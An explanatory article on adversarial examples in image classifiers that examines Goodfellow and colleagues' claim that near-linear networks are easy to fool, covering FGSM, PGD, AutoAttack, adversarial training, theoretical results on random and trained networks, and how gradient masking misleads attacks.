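# Do less linear neural networks resist adversarial examples?

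## The claim that networks which are easy to train are easy to fool

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. By 2013 such networks held the best published results on several image-recognition tasks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, a network labeled every photograph in a varied set "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

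Random noise reduces accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool a network. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are easy to fool because they are built from nearly linear parts. In its account, designers choose these parts because they are easy to train, but a nearly linear function of hundreds or thousands of inputs is also easy to fool. If that is right, less linear parts might make networks more resistant, and researchers have tried many of them. Judging the results requires some terminology and an understanding of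 the arithmetic behind the original argument.

### Budgets and accuracies

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every measurement of resistance needs a limit on the change. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most the attacker may change any single input value. If pixels range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.25 lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range. An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is a valid image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel and that the classifier misclassifies.

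Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Finding that perturbation exactly is infeasible for most large networks, so researchers run an attack, which is a search procedure for adversarial examples, and count the images for which it finds none. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the robust accuracy in a results table is an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it.

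### A weighted sum with 784 terms

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums. A unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise this sum and may move each input by at most ε. The best plan is to use the whole allowance everywhere, moving an input up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. In symbols the perturbation is ε·sign(w), and it changes the sum by

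ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the mean absolute weight. The budget applies to each input separately and does not shrink as inputs multiply, while the change in the sum grows in proportion to their number, for weights of a given average size. Many changes, each too small to matter, add up to a large one.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. With ε = 0.25 and an illustrative m = 0.1, the sum moves by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the terms cancel. When all weights have size m, the random shift has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, or 0.7 here. The adversarial shift is √n = 28 times that (somewhat less when the weights are unequal), which largely explains why a classifier can withstand heavy noise but fail under a faint, well-aimed change.

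Whether 19.6 is a large shift depends on how far the weighted sum was from the decision threshold, since doubling every weight doubles both. In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the weighted sum plus a constant is the logarithm of the odds. A model that gives the right class a probability of 99.99% has log-odds of about 9.2. Subtracting 19.6 brings the log-odds to −10.4, a probability of about 99.997% for the wrong class. A typical random shift of 0.7 would barely change the original probability. The example slightly overstates what an attacker can do, because a pixel already at 0 cannot be lowered in a valid image.

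Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case on real data. Their logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s. The worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25, which has an exact formula for this model, raised the error rate to 99%. They justified such a large perturbation by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

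### Linear by design

A deep network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums and applies an activation function after each. If every activation function were linear, the network would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so a useful network needs some nonlinearity. The 2014 argument starts from the claim that common designs have little nonlinearity because this makes them easier to train.

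Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is. Backpropagation computes these effects. For weights in the early layers, it multiplies together the slopes of the activation functions between those weights and the output. The logistic sigmoid, an older activation function, is an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4 and is close to zero at both ends. A unit at either end is saturated, meaning that its output hardly changes when its input does, and almost no training signal passes through it. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found that sigmoid units could drive the top hidden layer of a randomly initialised network into saturation, and that units escaped only slowly, which explained the plateaus sometimes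 seen during training. They also found that training converged substantially faster with better starting weights.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, avoids this problem differently. It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, max(0, z), so its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active. For a given image some units are on and the rest are off, and while that pattern holds, the network's output (before any final conversion to probabilities) is a linear function of the image. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, gave this as the reason for ReLU's success: "Because of this linearity, gradients flow well on the active paths". Their three-layer ReLU networks, trained without a preliminary unsupervised stage, had a test error of 1.43% on MNIST, against 1.57% for the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve. Softplus, a smoothed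 version of ReLU with no sharp corner, did worse than either at 1.77%. The corner therefore did no harm in that comparison, and Glorot and his colleagues suspected that the exact zeros helped.

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and returns the largest, so it is linear within each of several regions and, unlike a ReLU, has no off state in which its output is flat. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) designed it to work with dropout, which disables random units during training. They noted in *Maxout Networks* that maxout is "locally linear almost everywhere", while many popular activations have significant curvature. In a stress test on a large set of house-number photographs, a small ReLU network got stuck at a training error of 7.3%, while the maxout version reached 5.1%. They attributed the gap to ReLU units that fell to zero during dropout training and then received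 no gradient to bring them back.

The same difficulty was worse in networks for sequences, because the training signal has to travel back through every time step. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has units that keep the error signal at a constant size as it travels. Their networks could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

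Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. As they put it, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Engineers designed ReLU, maxout and LSTM networks to behave in very linear ways so that they would be easier to optimise. For the same reason, they tuned sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve. The researchers also suggest that better optimisation methods might one day train more nonlinear models that avoid this vulnerability.

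Ease of training and ease of fooling are plausibly linked because the gradients used in both come from the same chain of products. Backpropagation uses this chain to compute the gradient for the first layer's weights, and one extra step gives the gradient for the input, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the pixels. A design that keeps the chain from vanishing during training therefore also gives an attacker a usable gradient, though this does not guarantee that an adversarial example is nearby.

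### The explanation it set out to replace

Earlier guesses implied the opposite, that less linear networks would be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described a deep network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and proposed that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets". A test set would practically never contain one, yet the pockets might be scattered so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that almost every image is close to one. Others also blamed overfitting. They suggested that a flexible model with too little regularisation (any technique that discourages it from fitting accidents of the training data) would behave erratically away from its training examples.

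The analogy with rational numbers is coherent. A rule that gives every irrational number one label and every rational number another will almost never err on a randomly drawn real number, yet it has an error arbitrarily close to any point. But the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule, as *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out.

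The 2013 experiments already contained some evidence against the idea that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. They included classifiers with no hidden layer, which compute weighted sums and then apply softmax, the function that turns a set of scores into probabilities. For the least regularised of these, an average distortion of 0.062 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. For two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers, the figures were 0.058 and 0.065. The linear model was therefore about as easy to fool as the other two, when it should have been much harder to fool if extreme nonlinearity were the cause.

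Adversarial examples also transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, made adversarial examples against the first, and enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. If adversarial examples lay in precisely located pockets, those pockets would have to coincide in both networks to produce this result. Under the linear account, the networks need only have learned similar weights, because a direction that causes errors in one will then tend to cause errors in the other.

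Starting from one image of a 4, Goodfellow and colleagues moved along a single adversarial direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. The researchers also compared the mistakes of a deep maxout network and a plain softmax classifier. When both misclassified an adversarial example made against the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

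This is good evidence against pockets, but weaker evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples in deep networks. A linear classifier that fails shows that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity, but a deep network could still be fooled for another reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found more nonlinearity along adversarial directions than along random ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a strict reading of the linear account.

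### The fast gradient sign method and the results of 2014

The linear account also yields an attack. For a single weighted sum the best perturbation depends on the signs of the weights. For a whole network, replace the weights with the gradient of the loss J with respect to the input x, which gives the slope of the loss in each pixel. If the loss is close to linear within the budget, the most damaging perturbation is

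η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

and it raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one pass of backpropagation and one step. The 2013 attack had needed a slow optimisation for each image.

On the MNIST test set at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier attacked with FGSM had an error rate of 99.9% and an average confidence of 79.3% in its answers. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On these images, a convolutional maxout network (one that applies the same weights across different parts of the image) had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had left the CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is not directly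 comparable with one on the 0 to 1 scale.

Two control experiments fit the earlier √n arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise as large as the attack's perturbation. When the noise randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it misclassified 90.4%. Averaging twelve maxout networks also helped little, as the ensemble had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all of them together.

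These figures are now of historical interest, since they describe undefended networks under FGSM, which is now the weakest attack in regular use. They supported the paper's argument by showing that a crude linear approximation of a deep network's behaviour is accurate enough to fool it. A successful FGSM attack shows that a network has adversarial examples within the budget, but a failed one doesn't show that the network is resistant. Its loss may instead curve so much that a single straight step lands in the wrong place. This is a particular concern for networks built to be less linear.

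### Stronger attacks, and training against them

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with curvature by recomputing the gradient at each step. It takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient and, whenever a step would leave the budget, moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluations restart it several times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard method. Measured accuracy can depend considerably on the attack. At ε = 0.3, one of the paper's MNIST networks had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

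PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. FAB also uses the network's gradients but searches differently, while Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training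 data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

Adversarial training uses the same attacks to generate adversarial examples against the network as it trains, and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving clean and altered images equal weight, and cut their maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked much better. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or about 0.031. PGD training needed a large network, and small ones sometimes ended up giving every image the same label.

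Those networks used ReLU units, so near-linear parts do not rule out resistance. The 2014 paper did not claim that they do. It pointed out that a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image, which a purely linear model cannot do. Its criticism was of the functions that ordinary training finds when the parts are nearly linear.

### What the trade-off predicts

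If the argument is right, a less linear network, built from parts that bend more sharply, flatten out, or respond only near a stored pattern, should have higher robust accuracy than a more linear network of similar size and clean accuracy, when both are trained the same way and attacked with the same perturbation budget. It should also be harder to train, with slower progress or higher training error.

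Goodfellow and colleagues found early signs that less linear networks are harder to fool and harder to train. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a stored centre, still often misclassified FGSM examples, but with very low confidence. Every model they tried with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high training error.

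## What "less linear" and "resist" can mean, and whether the argument goes through

The 2014 argument suggests that networks built from less linear parts would resist adversarial examples. But "less linear" and "resist" can each refer to several properties, and a network can have one of these properties without the others.

### Nonlinearity in the unit, the network and the boundary

The most familiar kind of nonlinearity is the shape of a unit's response curve. A sigmoid bends at both ends, while ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner. Both are applied to a weighted sum, so small input changes add up before the curve has any effect. The curve then affects how much of the total shift reaches the output. In the earlier example, changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 moved a weighted sum by 19.6. If a sigmoid unit's sum starts at 5, its output is 0.993. The attack lowers the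 sum to −14.6 and the output to below one millionth.

A more basic change is to stop using weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) unit instead responds to the distance between the input x and a stored centre μ. Small changes can still accumulate, because squared distance is also a sum over pixels. A perturbation η changes it by 2(x − μ)·η + ‖η‖², and the first term is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, with weights 2(x − μ). A unit that responds only to the largest single-pixel difference between x and μ avoids this accumulation, because changing every pixel by ε changes that maximum by at most ε.

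Linearity can also describe the whole network's behaviour near an image. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it by the largest gap between the loss ℓ and its straight-line approximation within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ that change no pixel by more than ε

The shape of a network's activation function is a poor guide to γ. A ReLU network can change slope many times within the budget, while a sigmoid network can be almost linear if its units stay in the middle of their curves. Qin and colleagues also prove that a perturbation δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). A small gradient and a small γ therefore limit the damage an attack can do, so local linearity is an advantage. Robustly trained networks tend to be more locally linear, by about two orders of magnitude on ImageNet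 photographs according to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024).

Finally, the decision boundary may be curved. The boundary is the surface in the space of images where the classifier switches from one label to another. Logistic regression has a curved output but a flat boundary, so FGSM finds its exact worst-case perturbation.

| Classifier | Response curve | Weighted sum? | Decision boundary |
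|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Smooth S-shape | Yes | Flat |
| ReLU network | Two straight pieces | Yes | Flat pieces joined at angles |
| Single RBF unit with a threshold | Bell-shaped | No, distance from a centre | Sphere or ellipsoid |

None of these properties determines how far an image is from the boundary, because a curved boundary can pass as close to an image as a flat one can.

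### What counts as resisting

The weakest claim of resistance is a low error rate under one attack with fixed settings, since the attack may have missed adversarial examples.

"Resist" can also mean that the network has low confidence when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" only in this sense. Their shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its wrong answers. Such low confidence could help a system that can decline to answer. FGSM doesn't specifically search for confident mistakes, so the network would still need testing against an attack that does.

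The property that matters most for the original argument is the size of the smallest fooling perturbation. For a two-class linear classifier with score s = w·x + b, the smallest ε that brings an image to the boundary is

|s| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the earlier example, the score was 9.2 and the absolute values of the weights added up to 78.4, so the smallest ε that fools the network is about 0.117 (ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values). This number depends only on where the boundary is, not on the attack, the network's confidence or the size of its gradients. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the fraction of images that the network classifies correctly and that take a perturbation larger than ε to fool it.

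For a deep network, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, equal to the size of the perturbation found. A proof that no perturbation up to some size changes the label gives a lower bound. Such a proof is the strongest form of evidence, but the bound can be far below the true distance, so a network with a larger proven bound isn't always more resistant.

### The argument, premise by premise

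With these distinctions, the case for less linear networks has three steps:

1. Linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.
2. Trained networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them.
3. Less linear networks would therefore resist adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the first premise. They point out that the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score it has to overcome. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and added a little noise. Linear classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths amount to a root-mean-square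 change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with more than 50 times as many inputs.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2,500, a white image scores 2,500 above the threshold. The smallest ε that fools the classifier is then 2,500/5,000 = 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey. A person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

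The disagreement is over how the score grows as pixels are added. If an image has four times as many pixels and the weights keep the same average size, an attacker using the same ε can shift the score four times as far. In the enlarged digits, the score also grows about fourfold, because the new pixels repeat the evidence in the old ones. If the terms in the score mostly cancel, as they do when weights are random, the score only doubles and the smallest fooling ε is halved. High-dimensional linearity therefore produces adversarial examples when the score is small compared with the total weight. This supports the 2014 paper's weaker statement that a linear model "can have adversarial examples", but not the claim that linearity is always sufficient.

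Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt brings the boundary close to the images without causing more errors on them. They found that stronger regularisation reduced the effect in linear classifiers, so two equally linear models can differ greatly in how easy they are to fool.

The success of FGSM is reasonable evidence for the second premise, at least along the direction of the gradient. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because removing one sufficient cause leaves any others in place.

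One such cause is a geometric property called isoperimetry. In a high-dimensional space, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and a classifier gives each label to a substantial share of them, almost every input is close to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, note that this explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so how far the explanation applies to them depends on how they are distributed. Montanari and Wu also cite a proposal that classifiers rely on features of the data that predict the label but change under tiny perturbations. A nonlinear classifier could learn such features too.

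Goodfellow and colleagues call linearity the primary cause of adversarial examples, which is a stronger claim than that it is sufficient to cause them. If they are right, we can reasonably expect less linear networks to do better, but only experiments can show whether they do. Changing a network's units might not even make its behaviour much less linear. On adversarial images, they found that their RBF network predicted the answer of a linear softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and concluded that the RBF network had "a strong linear component".

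### The same decisions from a steeper curve

A classifier's output can become much less linear without the classifier becoming any more resistant to adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier computes a score s, converts it to a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses the positive class when s is above 0. Multiplying the score by 100 before the conversion makes the probability curve almost a step but doesn't change the score's sign. Every image therefore keeps its label, and every perturbation that fooled the original classifier also fools the new one.

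The gradients change greatly. The table below uses the same weights as before, whose absolute values sum to 78.4, and images from the positive class. Each slope is the rate at which the loss falls as s rises.

| Score s | Smallest fooling ε, both classifiers | Slope of loss, original | Slope of loss, steepened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 0.117 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻³⁹⁸ |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.27 | about 10⁻⁴² |
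| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.48 | 0.0045 |
| 0 | at the boundary | 0.5 | 50 |

In exact arithmetic FGSM would still work, because the steepening changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A computer, however, stores 10⁻³⁹⁸ as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM does not change the image, and the steepened classifier appears to withstand the attack perfectly. An attacker can get around this by dividing the score by 100, or by making adversarial examples against the original classifier and reusing them on the steepened one.

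The steepened classifier is also far less linear by Qin and colleagues' measure, γ. At ε = 0.25 the worst perturbation moves the score from 9.2 to −10.4. The original classifier's loss rises to 10.4 and the steepened classifier's to 1,040, while the straight-line approximation predicts almost no change in either. So γ is about 100 times larger for the steepened classifier, even though it is no more resistant than the original.

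Croce and Hein demonstrated the same effect on a real CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its scores were so large that almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero. Vanishing gradients like these are one form of obfuscated gradients. PGD with the usual loss only reduced accuracy to 78.94% at ε = 0.031, at all three step sizes they tried. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective, and their AutoAttack ensemble reduced accuracy to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they hadn't been misled, but someone who ran only the standard attack would have overestimated the robust accuracy by nearly a factor of two.

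The thought experiment only covers a curve applied to the finished score. Such a curve can't move the boundary, but curved units inside the network might.

### Random networks with almost any activation

Montanari and Wu studied the effect of curved units inside networks with random weights. Their basic network has n inputs and one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)

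Here σ is the activation function and the sign of f(x) is the label. Each entry of wᵢ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/n, and each aᵢ from one with variance 1/N. The input x is fixed, with Euclidean length √n, so each unit's weighted sum is typically about 1 in size.

The theorem places only weak conditions on the activation function, which must be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere. Its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, sigmoids, softplus, squares and sine waves all qualify. A step function doesn't qualify because it is discontinuous. The theorem also doesn't cover units that use something other than a weighted sum.

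The attack takes one step along the gradient, x′ = x − sign(f(x))·S·∇f(x), where S is the step size. Montanari and Wu prove that as n and N grow, some choice of S makes the probability of changing the label approach 1 while the size of the step relative to the input approaches 0. This relative size is roughly S/√n, and S can grow as slowly as one likes. Earlier theorems applied only if the number of units grew more slowly than exponentially in n, but this one applies however fast it grows.

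The main difficulty in the proof is that the direction of attack depends on the same random weights as the output. Montanari and Wu split the first-layer weights into a part that fixes the units' responses to x and a part at right angles to x, which remains random once those responses are known. They can then calculate what happens along the gradient. Each unit's weighted sum moves by an amount that shrinks as the network and input grow, so even a strongly curved activation is almost straight over that distance. The small effects nevertheless add up, and together they move the output towards the other label by about

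S·E[σ′(g)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian variable, σ′ is the slope of the activation and E denotes an average. The original output is itself roughly Gaussian, with variance E[σ(g)²]. Neither quantity grows with n, so a large enough fixed S almost always changes the sign.

For ReLU both averages are 1/2. A step size of 4 moves the output by 2, compared with a standard deviation of 0.71, and changes the label 99.5% of the time. The perturbation's length is about 2.8, which is 10% of the input's length when n = 784 and 0.7% for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. A sine wave is much less linear than ReLU, but by the same formulas a perturbation of this length changes the label 99.9% of the time. Making the response curve less linear does not help these random networks. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality implies that, in this limit, no activation whose average response is zero resists perturbations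 better than a straight line.

There are exceptions when the input is weak or the network is extremely deep. If an activation is flat below 1 and the input is too weak for any unit to reach 1, a small perturbation has no effect, but the network also gives the same output for every such input. The theorem extends to any fixed number of layers, but the bound on the perturbation gets worse when the depth is exponential in n. Montanari and Wu describe an earlier example of a network this deep, which is immune to gradient attacks because its output is nearly constant and it gives every input the same label. A deep network that often used both labels would have adversarial examples by isoperimetry, though its output might be too rough for a single gradient step to find them.

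A network with random weights is untrained, and as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) write in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, "trained networks are clearly not random". Training can align the weights with real images, so that the scores become much larger relative to the gradient than before training. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues used ReLU, which satisfies the theorem's conditions on the activation, and still resisted PGD on many images.

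### What a network can represent and what training finds

Goodfellow and colleagues had already qualified their argument along these lines. The universal approximation theorem implies that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a function that resists adversarial examples. But ordinary training only rewards correct answers on the training images, so it isn't guaranteed to find such a function.

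Vardi and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They considered training examples of length √n, no two too similar, and constructed a resistant network by hand, with one unit per example that is active for that example and off for all the others. If the inner product of any two examples is at most n/2, the unit for example xⱼ can compute ReLU(4xⱼ·x/n − 3). The input to the ReLU is then 1 at the unit's own example and at most −1 at the others, so no perturbation shorter than √n/8, an eighth of the input's length, can change the label of a training example.

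Vardi and colleagues then analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When gradient flow fits the training data perfectly, it tends towards networks that much smaller perturbations can fool than the handwritten network withstands. If the training examples are nearly orthogonal and there are about as many of them as input dimensions, the length of these perturbations stays constant as n grows, while the handwritten network withstands perturbations that grow with √n. A single perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools the trained network on every training example. This perturbation depends only on the data, so it also works on other networks of this type trained on the same examples. The theorem limits the size of the training set, but in their experiments the perturbation still worked on almost all examples in much larger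 sets.

The handwritten network and the trained one use the same piecewise-linear units. They differ in which function training selects, and the choice of activation can influence that. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) showed that gradient flow also produces accurate but easily fooled ReLU networks when the data form well-separated clusters. Min and Vidal (2024) asked in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* whether a different activation would change this. They raised the ReLU's output to a power p and divided it by a power of the weight vector's length, which penalises a unit whose weights point in a different direction from the input.

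In their model, each class contains several clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. With K clusters in total, they argue that ReLU units learn the average direction of each class. Such a classifier fails under perturbations only slightly longer than 1/√K. With a power of 3 or somewhat more, they expect units to learn individual cluster centres. They proved that a classifier with such units and a power of at least 2 withstands perturbations of almost 0.71, however many clusters there are, if the clusters are tight enough. These theorems are about classifiers constructed by hand. They conjecture that training finds such classifiers, and their experiments support this. The new units also made shallow networks much more robust on real datasets.

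The power helps because it shrinks small responses before the network adds them up. Suppose an input is at the centre of its cluster, where that cluster's unit outputs 1, and the other class has 100 clusters. An attacker spreads a perturbation of length r evenly over the directions of those 100 clusters, moving the input by r/10 in each. With ordinary ReLU units, the opposing responses add up to 100 × r/10 = 10r, which exceeds 1 when r passes 0.1. With squared responses, they add up to only r², so this attack needs a length of 1. The best attack also weakens the response of the input's own cluster unit and succeeds at about 0.71, the limit in the theorem. Taking the square root of each response would also make the units less linear, but it would enlarge small responses, so a perturbation of length 0.001 would be enough.

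## How nonlinearity can hide adversarial examples from an attack

An attack measures only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and we can't tell from that bound how much lower the true value is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. They also argue that slowing the search from, say, one second to ten doesn't make a network more robust.

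Less linear networks need particular care in testing, because the more the loss curves within the perturbation budget, the less accurately its gradient at a single point predicts the loss elsewhere in that range.

### A loss with a flat stretch

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by at most 0.1. The loss is 0.1 at the original image and stays there if the attacker brightens the pixel by any allowed amount or darkens it by up to 0.05. Darkening it further raises the loss by 0.4 for every additional 0.01. With two classes, the network misclassifies the image once the loss exceeds about 0.69.

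| Change to the pixel | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Label | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |

The slope at the original image is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. PGD does the same if it starts from the original image, however many steps it takes. A network whose loss stayed at 0.1 across the whole range really would resist, but its gradient at the original image is also zero, so both attacks would produce the same result.

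A slight tilt in the loss can send the attack in the wrong direction instead of stopping it. If the loss also rises by 0.002 for every 0.01 of extra brightness, FGSM moves the pixel to +0.10, where the loss is 0.12 and the label is still right. PGD reaches the same point and stays there, while the adversarial examples are in the opposite direction.

Random starting points help in this example. A quarter of them land on the steep part, from which PGD climbs to −0.10 and succeeds, so ten restarts all fail only about 6% of the time. Random starts can be far less likely to succeed on a whole image. If a successful start had to land in the right quarter of the range for each of 20 pixels, each start would have about a one in a trillion chance of succeeding.

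### How gradients go wrong

Athalye and colleagues say that a defence obfuscates gradients if its design necessarily deprives attackers of useful ones. Gradient masking is the broader term, and also covers networks that learn during training to give misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe three types of obfuscated gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. Steps, rounding and other discontinuities tend to produce them. For example, rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth gives a function whose slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. But raising a pixel from 0.52 by 0.031 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the rounding more than triples the perturbation even though it leaves no useful gradient. Numerical faults can also shatter gradients. A differentiable function can too, if following its slope doesn't lead to a higher loss overall,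 which might happen with an activation that oscillates rapidly.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness when the network is used, such as switching off random units or resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. This randomness doesn't require any particular nonlinearity.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when backpropagation multiplies many slopes together. Ten slopes of 0.25 multiply to about one millionth, and ten slopes of 4 to about one million. Activations with flat regions, such as saturated sigmoids, tend to make gradients vanish, and very steep ones can make them explode. In the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the usual cause of vanishing or exploding gradients was a long computation that repeatedly fed a network's output back in as input.

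### Signs of a failing attack

Some results can't occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably become stuck. A large step can jump over a dip in the loss that traps an attack taking small steps.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one that uses them. An attacker with full access to the network could always ignore the gradients and run the other attack.
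- An unlimited budget doesn't bring 100% success. On a 0 to 1 scale, ε = 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, including one from a different class. Only a classifier that never changes its answer could survive this.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes mostly cancel out, so trying 100,000 or more random points should be a much worse method than following a useful gradient.
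- A much larger budget barely increases the success rate. It contains every perturbation that the smaller one allowed, plus many more.

These signs can reveal masking but can't rule it out. In a February 2018 preprint, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of them. They omitted this claim from the published version and warned there that the signs may not cover every case.

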